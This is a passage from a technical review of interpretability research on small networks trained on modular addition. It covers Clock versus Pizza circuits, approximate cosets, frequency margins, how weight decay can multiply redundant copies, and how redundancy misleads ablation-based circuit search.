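$$\text{matched phases:}\quad \cos^2\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{independent phases:}\quad \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

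Matched phases therefore produce a squared version of the Pizza's distance factor (or, with ReLU, the factor itself), and independent phases produce the Clock's logits. This explains why MLPs with concatenated embeddings can score like Clocks without attention. It also supports the view of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance mainly detect whether phases match.

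### A disc inside the standard Clock network

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the trained models that Zhong and colleagues had released, including Model A (the Pizza) and Model B (the Clock). They computed the principal components of the inputs to one group of neurons in each, at frequency 17 in Model A and 21 in Model B. In both models, the first two components accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc, whereas an ideal Clock would have produced a circle. In an MLP with concatenated embeddings, four components each accounted for about 25%, the pattern of a torus.

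They then trained 703 one-hidden-layer networks for each of four architectures, all with p = 59. (One sentence in the main text could mean 703 in total, but the appendix gives the number per architecture.) For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most strongly. If a neuron's phases match, this pair has a = b. They also recorded the center of mass of each neuron's activation as a second estimate of the phases.

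To compare architectures, they used maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero if they are identical. The main text gives distances of 0.0237 and 0.0181 between constant and ordinary attention for the two kinds of record. The appendix gives larger values, 0.0338 and 0.0210. The table uses the appendix's figures because only the appendix also reports the comparisons with MLPs.

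| Architectures compared | Strongest activation | Center of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention, ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| MLP with added embeddings, constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| MLP with added embeddings, ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| MLP with concatenated embeddings, constant attention | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| MLP with concatenated embeddings, ordinary attention | 0.172 | 0.195 |
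| MLP with added embeddings, MLP with concatenated embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

By this measure, the two transformers are closer to each other than to either MLP. But they differ too consistently for chance to explain it, and neurons deviate further from a = b under ordinary attention.

The gap between constant attention and the MLP with added embeddings is surprising, because both supposedly only add the two embeddings. A likely reason is the transformer's skip connection, which carries the second number's embedding around the attention heads, so the neurons receive the two numbers slightly unequally.

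Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 random starts for each kind. They identified shapes by counting holes, since a circle has one and a disc has none. In the first layer, both transformers and the MLP with added embeddings mostly had discs. Later layers had discs or circles, in nearly the same proportions for both kinds of attention. However, the method tends to miss small holes, and every disc in the logits that the researchers checked by hand was actually a ring.

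### Approximate cosets and the Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm at a more abstract level. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers satisfy the first condition and seven satisfy the second, but only 10 satisfies both. Each set of numbers with the same remainder for a given divisor is a coset. A network could add modulo 91 (7 × 13) by working out which coset for each divisor contains the answer, then finding the number the two cosets share.

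A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide the numbers into cosets, but waves can provide something similar. On a circle of 12 numbers, the wave with frequency 4 repeats every three numbers. It equals 1 at 0, 3, 6 and 9 and −0.5 everywhere else, so it picks out an exact coset. On a circle of 13 numbers, the wave with the same frequency repeats every 3.25 numbers, so its peaks don't all fall on whole numbers.

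| Number | Value of the wave, p = 13 and k = 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 10 | 0.89 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.57 |
| 4 and 9 | 0.12 |
| 1, 2, 5, 8, 11 and 12 | negative |

The wave is positive at 0 and at the numbers within three steps of size 3 from it, going forward (3, 6, 9) or backward (10, 7, 4). McCracken and colleagues call a run of equally spaced numbers like this an **approximate coset**. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a neuron with this wave as its input would respond only to these seven numbers, and most strongly to 0.

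Neurons that share a frequency together raise the logits of candidates in an approximate coset around the right answer, and this coset is different for each frequency. When the network adds up the contributions from all frequencies, the right answer gets the highest logit because it is in the middle of every approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues call this the **approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem**, and it needs only a few frequencies.

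The evidence that networks tend to learn remainders is mixed. With modulus 66, all the architectures used frequencies that give exact cosets more often than other frequencies. With modulus 91, MLPs trained from 100,000 random starts used all frequencies about equally, as they did with the prime modulus 89. McCracken and colleagues took this as a reason to extend the idea of a coset. One could also conclude that networks simply combine waves, and that the theorem is a helpful analogy for what the sum achieves.

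The description by McCracken and colleagues rules out a lookup table but doesn't distinguish Clock from Pizza. They acknowledge that their main theorem holds for any neuron whose input is a wave. An ideal Clock also fits the description, because it adds waves that peak together at the right answer. Clock and Pizza differ in how they get from a and b to waves in a + b, which the description doesn't specify. McCracken and colleagues accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could carry out the same procedure.

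There is a similar dispute about networks that combine permutations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these networks multiply matrices, but according to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that move the first object to third place. The logits cannot settle this dispute, which is only about the operations inside the network. For the matrices that mattered most in the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, the predicted logit for a candidate answer is proportional to one less than the number of objects it puts in the right place. A circuit that checked the objects separately and counted the matches would produce the same logits up to a constant.

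### Differences that remain

Models A and B still behave differently. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each model's embedding to one circle, Model A's accuracy dropped to zero at certain values of a − b, while Model B's did not depend on a − b.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that Model B's logits must also depend on a − b, because its neurons activate most strongly when a is close to b. But they found this pattern by summing the activations of a group of neurons, which the network never does. The logits are better evidence, and they depend on a − b far less in Model B than in Model A. This weaker dependence doesn't show that Model B multiplies its inputs, because the constant-attention networks of Yip and colleagues also had Clock-like logits.

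With the MLPs included, the re-test of the older metrics gives some support to both sides. On distance irrelevance, each kind of attention was more than three times as far from either MLP as from the other kind of attention. On gradient symmetricity, the two kinds of attention were about 80% as far apart as ordinary attention and the MLP with added embeddings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics", but their gradient symmetricity results don't support this.

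Attention may also do work that a study of first-layer neurons would miss:

- Two components accounted for more than 99% of the variation in Model B's group of neurons, but the remaining fraction of a percent could contain products of the inputs. A small part of the variation can still affect the logits.
- A skip connection also carries attention's output past the neurons to the logits. If the heads multiply the inputs, some of the result could reach the logits without passing through any neuron.
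- The plotted group covers only one of Model B's frequencies, which may not represent the rest. Attention heads can multiply waves at some frequencies and not at others, as in the main network of Nanda and colleagues.

### Different training settings

The newer networks also trained under very different conditions.

| Networks | Modulus | Share of table used | Pairs per update | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
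| Nanda and colleagues, main network | 113 | 30% | whole training set | 1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 59 | 80% | whole training set | 2 |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, constant attention | 59 | 90% | 59 | 0.000001 |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, ordinary attention | 59 | 90% | 59 | 0.000025 |

The weight decay values can't be compared directly, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a different optimizer and list a penalty on squared weights, but their regularization was probably much weaker. A network trained on 90% of the table is also unlikely to memorize first and generalize later, so these networks may never have gone through a long cleanup.

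This could matter if ordinary attention networks start out Pizza-like and become more Clock-like with further training, as happened in the one run that Zhong and colleagues followed over time. The newer networks might then resemble an early stage of the older ones. However, the settings cannot explain everything, because Model B was trained under the older settings and its neurons still formed a disc.

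### Where the claims conflict

McCracken and colleagues' procedure is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' two algorithms, because it describes what both achieve but not how. In Chughtai and colleagues' terms, it supports *weak universality* (networks share underlying principles) but not *strong universality* (networks share circuits).

The two accounts of Model B conflict. According to Zhong and colleagues, a Clock has already added the angles by the time attention finishes, so its neurons should receive a circle. But at the frequency that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined, Model B's neurons mostly receive a disc. The newer account fits this evidence better, and the original description of Model B is at least incomplete.

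Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go too far when they write that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their theorem assumes simple neurons, which excludes the Clock from the start, so it cannot establish this. The claim depends on how well simple neurons describe real networks, and they report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a wave in a + b.

Whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms also depends on where a Clock has to do its multiplying. In the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, attention did some of it and the MLP neurons did the rest. If the multiplying can happen in either place, a network can be a Clock even if its neurons receive a disc. The conference abstract of *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, is closer to this view, since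 it describes Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock terms in later layers and the logits, under both kinds of attention.

Other work from 2026 doesn't settle the question. A study by He and colleagues also found single-frequency neurons with aligned phases, but in a network without attention. *Assign and Add* (2026) identifies a known addition circuit in a larger task, on the evidence that the input to one neuron closely matches Andrey Gromov's formula. That formula is also a sum of two waves, so a match in one neuron is weak evidence about the whole algorithm. The match doesn't show whether the phases match across the group or whether attention contributes a product elsewhere.

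A more direct test would be to replace the inputs to Model B's first-layer neurons with fitted sums of two waves. McCracken and colleagues made similar replacements but tested accuracy, which can stay at 100% while the logits change. If Model B's correct logits began to depend strongly on a − b after the replacement, that would mean the model behaves like a Clock because of the small remainder that the disc leaves out.

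## Several copies of the same algorithm

Networks that add angles or average points usually do so on more than one circle. The main network of Nanda and colleagues uses five circles, and Model A, the Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, relies mainly on three. Each circle has its own frequency, and the circuit that works on it is one copy of the algorithm. Neurons that share a frequency belong to the same copy. Frequencies k and p − k count as the same frequency because they produce the same cosines.

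A copy is **spare** if the network would do just as well without it, and **complementary** if it corrects errors that the other copies would make. A copy can be spare when judged by accuracy but complementary when judged by the margin, which is the gap between the logit of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

### Margins with one, two and three frequencies

Take an exact Clock with p = 59 and a single frequency of strength 1. Its margin is

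$$1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{59}\approx 0.0057$$

The frequency doesn't change a single circuit's margin, because some wrong answer is always right next to the correct one on the circle. That neighbor is the answer 7 away at frequency 17, 20 away at frequency 3, and 4 away at frequency 44. Three circuits at the same frequency would only triple the margin, to 0.017. Three different frequencies give a much larger margin because the closest wrong answers are different at each frequency. The table uses the frequencies of Model A's main circles.

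| Frequencies in use | Margin |
|---|---|
| any one | 0.0057 |
| 17 and 3 | 0.14 |
| 3 and 44 | 0.14 |
| 17 and 44 | 0.34 |
| 17, 3 and 44 | 1.06 |

With all three frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answer is 20 away from the right one. It scores 0.99 at frequency 3 and 0.86 at frequency 44 but only 0.08 at frequency 17, for a total of 1.94, compared with 3 for the right answer.

Every margin in the table is positive, so in exact arithmetic any single copy would answer every question correctly and the other two would be spare. But trained networks are imprecise. Suppose errors elsewhere in the network can shift the gap between two logits by up to 0.1. Then no copy is reliable alone, but any two together are, so the network can lose any one of the three. If the errors reach 0.5, all three are necessary. Whether a copy is spare therefore depends on the size of these errors as well as on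 the other copies.

### Isolating the circles

Zhong and colleagues used circle isolation to measure what each circle contributes. They kept only chosen principal components of the embedding, two per circle, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Model A answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. Model B, their Clock network, answered 100% correctly with three circles.

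The Pizza depends more on having several copies because each copy works poorly on pairs of inputs that lie on opposite sides of its circle. For each of Model A's main circles, the table shows the size of the right answer's logit, as a share of its maximum, at the difference between inputs where that circle is weakest.

| Difference between a and b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
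| 26 | 3% | 53% | 34% |
| 10 | 93% | 3% | 13% |
| 2 | 24% | 95% | 3% |

At each of these differences, at least one other circle still gives a usable signal, so the copies complement each other, but they compensate only partly. For an ideal Pizza with these three circles at equal strength, the margin is 1.06 when a = b but only about 0.07 when the inputs differ by 26. An ideal Clock has a margin of 1.06 for every pair. This contrast may explain why three circles were enough for Model B and not quite enough for Model A.

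### Pizzas in pairs

Model A also has three fainter circles, each paired with one of the main ones. Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. The partner of a circle with frequency k has frequency 2k, so the partners here have frequencies 34, 6 and 29. Doubling the frequency doubles every angle, so two numbers 180° apart on the main circle are at the same point on its partner. The pairs hardest for the main circle therefore have midpoints far from the center of the partner circle.

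The partner doesn't have to double the midpoint's angle, because the midpoint of a and b on a circle of frequency 2k is

$$\cos(w_k(a-b))\,\big(\cos(w_k(a+b)),\ \sin(w_k(a+b))\big)$$

This point already lies along the direction of a + b on the main circle, except that the factor in front can be negative. The network reads it with a minus sign, which gives the logit

$$-\cos(w_k(a-b))\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

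This formula accounted for 97% to 98% of the variation in Model A's logits when Zhong and colleagues isolated each partner. Yip and colleagues later found the same correction in constant-attention networks. Strictly speaking, a partner is a helper rather than another copy, because it doesn't take the absolute values that define the Pizza.

The next table shows how the main circle and its partner combine. The last column adds the partner at a third of the main circle's strength, a value chosen for illustration.

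| Angle between a and b on the main circle | Main circle's logit for the right answer | Partner's logit | Main circle plus a third of the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The main circle can outweigh the partner's negative contribution when a and b are close together, but a partner alone would count against the right answer for about half of all pairs. Predictably, the three partners by themselves gave only 16.7% accuracy. This low accuracy doesn't mean they are useless alongside the main circles.

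Zhong and colleagues conjecture that three circles get a head start from the random initial weights, that the partners form to cover these circles' blind spots, and that weight decay then prunes the partners. One observation fits this account. Removing a partner-like circle from a constant-attention network at epoch 600 cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, whereas removing all three partners from the finished Model A cut it only from 100% to 99.7%. But these were different runs, and they didn't train without weight decay to test its role.

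The paper also gives two accuracies for the three main circles, 91.4% in the text and 99.7% in a footnote. Zhong and colleagues don't comment on the difference, but it probably comes from how much of the embedding they deleted. The 91.4% comes from keeping only the first six principal components. The appendix gives 99.7% as the accuracy after deleting only the partner circles, which leaves every other faint direction of the embedding in place. If the footnote refers to the same measurement, keeping those faint directions reduces the number of wrong answers from about 300 of the 3,481 pairs to about 10.

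### How many frequencies are enough

Each added frequency places the possible answers on another circle. A wrong answer can score nearly as high as the correct one only if the two are close together on every circle, and the chance of that falls exponentially as circles are added. A modulus of n has n − 1 wrong answers to rule out, so the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

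McCracken and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose a network adds m cosines of equal strength whose frequencies are chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than δm, a fraction δ of its own logit, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For a lead of one tenth (δ = 0.1) with 90% probability, the formula gives these numbers.

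| Modulus | Frequencies needed |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5 |
| 113 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 13 |

The main network of Nanda and colleagues has five frequencies, close to the six in the table. McCracken and colleagues also counted the frequencies in trained networks across a wide range of prime and composite moduli. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well for MLPs and for transformers with either constant or ordinary attention. Networks with a single frequency appeared only with extreme training settings.

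### The largest margin uses every frequency

Having enough frequencies is different from having the best number. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked which network has the largest possible margin for a fixed total size of weights. Their network has one hidden layer, no attention and a squaring activation, and the margin they maximize is the smallest one over the full table of pairs. They proved that if p is an odd prime and the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the best solution has two properties:

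- Every neuron's weights are cosine waves of a single frequency.
- Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

A standard identity shows why using every frequency helps. For any wrong answer at distance d from the right one,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{p} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

When all frequencies have equal strength, every wrong answer has the same logit, and none comes close to the right answer. For p = 59, the right answer has a logit of 29 and every wrong answer has a logit of −0.5. The margin of 29.5 is just over 1 per frequency, compared with 0.35 per frequency for the set 17, 3 and 44.

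An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues provides the connection to training. As regularization becomes vanishingly weak, the network with the lowest regularized loss approaches the largest margin possible for its weight size, though training may not find that network. Morwani and colleagues use an unusual measure of size, the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. A neuron's effect on the logits also grows with the cube of its weights, so it can be split into several smaller neurons with the same combined effect without increasing this measure. Wei and colleagues' theorem also holds for other measures, including the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay penalizes, but Morwani and colleagues proved the two properties only for the cubic one. When they trained networks with the cubic penalty, the margin approached the predicted maximum and all frequencies appeared.

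### Frequencies compete from the start

The margin results describe good final solutions but not how training selects frequencies. He et al. studied this selection in their two-layer network. At the start, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. These frequencies then compete within the neuron, and the outcome depends on each one's initial strength and on how well its phases line up. In a trained neuron, the phase of the output wave is twice that of the input wave, so a frequency is well aligned if its initial phases are close to this relation. He et al. proved that a frequency that starts strong and well aligned grows exponentially faster than the others and takes over the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

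Frequencies compete separately within each neuron, so a wide network ends up with many winning frequencies. With p = 23 there are only 11 frequencies, and the network's 512 neurons covered all of them, with an average of about 47 neurons per frequency.

If each neuron picked its frequency independently and at random, the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied would also be expected to use nearly all the available frequencies. With 512 neurons and 56 equally likely frequencies, the chance of missing even one is below 1%, yet the network kept only five. One reason is probably that all its neurons receive the input numbers through the same trained embedding, so a frequency that is weak in the embedding is weak for every neuron. McCracken and colleagues found that one-hidden-layer MLPs without a trained embedding use every available frequency, about half as many as the modulus, and that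 adding a trained embedding or more layers greatly reduces the number.

Frequencies in a transformer can also keep competing long after training starts. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of training runs with every intermediate state saved, a one-layer transformer with p = 113 ended with four frequencies. Their circles formed one after another, at about epochs 4,100, 8,400, 9,600 and 10,300. A fifth frequency accounted for 7% of the variation in the embedding at epoch 12,000, before training pruned it. Another run with the same settings, data and random seed ended with five frequencies. 575-lab attributes this to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor, so in this setup the starting weights alone don't determine which frequencies remain.

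### Copies that multiply under weight decay

In these transformers, training removed surplus frequencies. Schiffman (2026) found the opposite in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*. He trained three two-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 53, with a weight decay of 1, dropout of 0.1 and batches of 512 pairs. All three had grokked by epoch 800. At epoch 900 he duplicated each network and trained both versions to epoch 20,000, one with weight decay and the other without it.

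To follow the computation, Schiffman looked for directions in the network's internal values that vary with the input and also affect the logits. He ranked them by the combination of these two properties and ran two tests on unseen pairs:

- **Sufficient dimensions.** How many of the top directions preserve the network's accuracy if everything else is removed?
- **Necessary dimensions.** How many of the top directions must he remove before accuracy falls to about chance?

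The *core* is the set of top directions that passes both tests and accounts for 99% of the ranking score. It grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 with weight decay on, but stayed compact with weight decay off. Dropout was on in both versions, so dropout alone did not cause the growth.

The number of sufficient dimensions hardly changed, and nearly all the growth was in the necessary ones. At epoch 2,000, about 10 dimensions were sufficient and 18 were necessary. This pattern is expected if the network has spare copies of the algorithm, because a few circles can do the whole task, but breaking the network requires removing many more, since the remaining circles can still do the task. The extra dimensions can't be stored training answers, which would not support accuracy on unseen pairs.

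(The figure of 50 is approximate. Schiffman's method can rank at most 53 directions in this network, and in 30% of the measurements after epoch 7,000 the core exceeded that number, reaching as many as 68. It is safer to read the result as "nearly all the available dimensions".)

Schiffman also counted rotations. For each answer c, he averaged the core's values over all unseen pairs with that answer, then fitted a linear map that takes the average for c to the average for c + 1. If the network places answers on circles, this map is a set of rotations, one for each frequency, which he calls rotational modes. With p = 53, there can be at most 26. The count approached 26 by the end of training with weight decay but stayed low without it.

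The mode count is weaker evidence of redundancy than it may seem. After centering, the 53 averages can span at most 52 dimensions. If they span all 52, an exact linear map from each average to the next always exists, and its rotations include all 26 modes, whatever the network computes. A count near 26 is therefore almost automatic once the averages fill the space. The removal tests are stronger evidence because they measure what the network can still do after a removal.

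### Why small weights can favor many copies

Weight decay is meant to keep networks simple, but it penalizes the total size of the weights, not the number of circuits. Schiffman argues that sharing the work among more circuits can reduce that total, so weight decay could add circuits.

Let $\alpha_k \ge 0$ be the strength of the copy at frequency k. Against the answer next to the right one, this copy contributes $\alpha_k\psi_k$ to the margin, where

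$$\psi_k = 1-\cos\frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

After grokking, the loss is tiny and weight decay dominates, so training looks for the smallest weights that keep the margin at some required level δ. If the squared size of the weights is about $\sum_k\alpha_k^2$, the problem is

$$\text{minimize } \sum_k \alpha_k^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k \alpha_k\psi_k \ge \delta$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the sum of products of two lists can't exceed the product of their lengths. Applied here, it gives

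$$\delta \le \sum_k \alpha_k\psi_k \le \lVert\alpha\rVert\,\lVert\psi\rVert \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \lVert\alpha\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\delta^2}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}$$

At the minimum, the two lists are proportional, so $\alpha_k = \delta\psi_k/\lVert\psi\rVert^2$. Every $\psi_k$ is positive, so every copy is active. For odd p, $\lVert\psi\rVert^2 = 3p/4$, which is 39.75 for p = 53. The best single frequency has a squared contribution of 3.99, so using all 26 frequencies cuts the squared size of the weights to about a tenth.

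In this version the strongest copy is about 285 times as strong as the weakest, because the calculation includes only one neighboring answer. Requiring the same lead over every wrong answer strengthens the conclusion. Each frequency contributes equally to the lead averaged over all wrong answers, so by the same inequality, equal strengths are the most efficient way to reach a given average. By the identity above, equal strengths also give the same lead over every wrong answer, so no other arrangement meets the requirement more efficiently.

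Schiffman assumes that the copies occupy nearly orthogonal parts of the weights, meaning that they share hardly any weights. Overlap would change how much additional copies reduce the penalty, and he notes that it reduces the effective redundancy. The formula also requires that doubling a copy's strength doubles its weights and so quadruples its penalty. That would hold if only one layer of weights changed. If several layers grow together, their effects multiply, and the penalty for one strong copy falls relative to the penalty for several weak ones.

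This second assumption can reverse the result. The table gives the margin for p = 59 when the total penalty is 1 and the active copies have equal strength and share no weights.

| Active frequencies | One layer of weights grows | Two layers grow together | Three layers grow together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| 3 (17, 3 and 44) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| all 29 | 5.5 | 1.02 | 0.19 |

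Using every frequency is much better with one or two layers, but with three layers these three frequencies do slightly better than all 29. This rough calculation matches the pattern McCracken and colleagues found. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trained embedding has two layers of weights and uses every frequency, while adding a layer or a trained embedding makes it use only a few. The calculation also makes Schiffman's result more surprising, because his transformers have a trained embedding and two layers.

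### Copies and the time to grok

Schiffman also uses the redundancy to predict how long grokking takes. He models the margin m on unseen pairs as starting near zero after memorization and then following

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\omega m + c\,\omega\lVert\psi\rVert^2$$

where ω is the weight decay and c a constant. The first term is weight decay shrinking the margin. The second is the push from small corrections that keep the training loss near zero while the weights shrink. Schiffman assumes that this push is proportional to weight decay. Because every frequency adds to $\lVert\psi\rVert^2$, the push also grows in proportion to p.

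The margin then rises toward a ceiling that is proportional to p, and the network groks when the margin crosses a threshold. The delay between memorization and generalization is

$$\tau = -\Omega\,\ln\left(1-\frac{p_\text{crit}}{p}\right) \approx \frac{\Omega\,p_\text{crit}}{p}$$

Here Ω is a timescale proportional to 1/ω, and the approximation holds when p is well above $p_\text{crit}$. Below $p_\text{crit}$ the ceiling is lower than the threshold, so the network never groks.

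Schiffman tested six weight decay strengths with the modulus p = 53, and seven moduli from 31 to 101 with a weight decay of 1. Each setting had 12 random starts, and every network trained on half the table.

| | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Measured power of weight decay (prediction: −1) | −1.02 | −0.95 |
| Fitted Ω, in training steps | 2,767 | about 3,800 |
| Fitted critical modulus | 23.1 | about 21 |
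| R² of the fit across moduli | 0.998 | 0.995 |

With the two-layer values, the formula gives delays of about 4,300 steps at p = 31, 1,900 at p = 53 and 890 at p = 101. Networks with moduli of 11, 13 and 17 had not grokked after 50,000 steps, as the law predicts.

A larger modulus also means a larger training set, so Schiffman ran a control that enlarged the training set while keeping the modulus at p = 31. In one version, a network learned two to four separate copies of the arithmetic, each with its own symbols. In the other, every number had two or three interchangeable symbols. The delay stayed within 34% of the law's value for p = 31. It should have dropped sharply if the number of examples controlled it, and a prediction from that number was off by a factor of two to four.

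This control rules out the raw number of examples as the cause, but it doesn't isolate redundancy. Tian's analysis implies that the share of the table a network needs falls as the modulus grows. If the training share stays at one half, a larger modulus gives the network more data relative to the minimum it needs, which could also speed up grokking. The control leaves the training share unchanged, so it can't separate this effect from redundancy. A more direct test would hold the modulus fixed and limit how many frequencies the network can represent.

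### Why other networks stay sparse

Schiffman's growth conflicts with several other networks that trained for a long time with weight decay on.

| Network | Modulus | Share of table | Layers | Pairs per update | Weight decay | Epochs | Frequencies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, main network | 113 | 30% | 1 | whole training set | 1 | 40,000 | 5 |
| Zhong and colleagues, Model A | 59 | 80% | 1 | whole training set | 2 | 20,000 | 3, plus 3 faint partners |
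| 575-lab | 53 | 50% | 1 | whole training set | 1 | 20,000 | 4 |
| Schiffman | 53 | 50% | 2 | 512 | 1 | 20,000 | close to 26 |

Part of the gap could come from how each group counts. The first three rows count strong circles in the embedding, while Schiffman's modes can be weak. In the 575-lab network, for example, the four frequencies account for 96% of the variation in the embedding, and the remaining 4% could include weak modes. But counting doesn't explain the whole gap. Nanda and colleagues reduced their network's performance to chance by removing its key frequencies, which occupy ten directions in the MLP's output. Schiffman had to remove about five times as many directions from a network with a smaller modulus.

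The 575-lab run with p = 53 is the most useful comparison. It matches Schiffman's in modulus, share of the table, weight decay and number of epochs, so none of these can explain the difference by itself. Insufficient training is also an unlikely explanation, because in 575-lab's longer run, with p = 113, the embedding stopped changing after epoch 15,000, though training continued for another 25,000 epochs.

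Several other differences could matter:

- **Dropout.** Only Schiffman lists it. Dropout rewards a network for storing the same information in several places, as Doshi and colleagues also suggested. His networks didn't grow with dropout alone, but growth may require dropout and weight decay together.
- **Small batches.** Each update in Schiffman's networks uses only part of the training set, so the updates are noisier. That noise could keep weak frequencies alive that would otherwise fade.
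- **A second layer.** Schiffman repeated his measurements of grokking time with one-layer networks, but that experiment didn't track the growth of the core. The results of McCracken and colleagues suggest that depth reduces the number of frequencies, so this explanation looks weaker.
- **The training target.** Schiffman's networks also have to predict b after seeing only a, which is impossible to do well. The loss at that position never approaches zero and keeps producing updates.

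Layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal values, is another candidate if Schiffman's transformers include it. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, and 575-lab do not. Rescaling would change how the size of the weights affects the logits, and therefore the penalty for an additional copy.

Dropout combined with weight decay seems the most plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it. One could start from the 575-lab setup, add dropout, small batches and a second layer one at a time, and repeat Schiffman's removal tests at each stage.

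A sparse network may also be unable to reach a lower-norm solution that uses more frequencies. When several layers have to grow together, a very weak frequency gets only a small gradient from the loss, while weight decay shrinks it at the same rate as everything else. It may disappear before it is strong enough to help. The minimum-norm argument only describes the best possible solution, so a network that stays at four frequencies doesn't refute it.

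### More regularization, fewer memories, more copies

Weight decay can therefore reduce one kind of redundancy and increase another. It removes stored answers when the general rule can produce them with smaller weights, but it can also spread that rule over more frequencies when several weak copies incur a smaller weight penalty than a few strong ones. In Schiffman's networks, a weight decay of 1 accompanied grokking and then increased the number of copies, which stopped growing when weight decay was turned off. In the transformers of Zhong and colleagues and 575-lab, similar pressure seems to have removed surplus circles.

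The number of active circuits is therefore a poor measure of how much memorization remains. That number rose considerably in Schiffman's networks between epochs 900 and 20,000, but the added directions helped with pairs the networks had never seen, so they were part of the rule. Stronger weight decay would be the wrong way to try to remove them.

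## How redundancy misleads ablation and circuit search

Researchers usually find circuits by ablation, testing whether a part is necessary for the task or sufficient for it. Both tests can mislead when two circuits do the same job.

Suppose a network for addition modulo 113 contains circuits A and B. Each adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, and every wrong answer has a logit of 0.

| Circuits left in place | Logit of the right answer | Accuracy | Loss |
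|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 100% | 0.0000002 |
| A only | 10 | 100% | 0.005 |
| B only | 10 | 100% | 0.005 |
| neither | 0 | chance | 4.73 |

If either of two circuits, A and B, is enough for the network to answer correctly, the pair behaves like a logical OR. Removing either circuit alone changes no answers, so someone who ablates one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Someone who keeps only A gets perfect accuracy and may take A for the full explanation, though keeping only B would give the same accuracy.

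When two circuits, A and B, can each produce the output alone, a search for the smallest sufficient circuit drops one of them. Such a search typically goes through the network's parts and deletes each one the output doesn't need. If it reaches A first, it deletes A, which makes B necessary, so it keeps B. If it reaches B first, it keeps A. Either result passes the tests for sufficiency and necessity, but neither shows that the other circuit existed.

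Removing either circuit raises the loss, but search programs still drop a spare circuit if removing it raises the loss by less than a chosen threshold.

### Active redundancy and backup

In this example, A and B both contribute to every answer, which is active redundancy. A backup contributes little or nothing while the main circuit is in place and takes over only after that circuit is removed. The accuracies in the table would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires measuring what B adds to the logit while A is still in place, which is 10 if B is active and about 0 if B is a backup.

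Backup was the first kind of redundancy that researchers documented in language models. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave the ball to", where the right answer is Mary. This task is called indirect object identification. They found attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads that had been mostly inactive began copying it. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

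Later work reported redundancy in undamaged models. Dutta and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2 7B, a larger model from Meta, writes the answer through several parallel pathways when it reasons step by step. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that GPT-2 also has several circuits for one task, and that backup heads can't explain them because the circuits are active in normal operation.

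### A network built to be redundant

It is hard to tell what a search has missed without knowing what the network contains. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) avoided this problem by building redundancy into a toy network. The network is given a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign and has to repeat the number. It has two attention layers with one head each, no MLP, and a final projection matrix.

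During 5,000 training steps, each of the two attention layers' contributions was dropped with a probability of 0.4, but at least one was always kept. The network therefore had only one layer's contribution about 64% of the time, and it learned to copy the number in both layers. Either layer is enough, so the two form an OR, but the final projection has no substitute.

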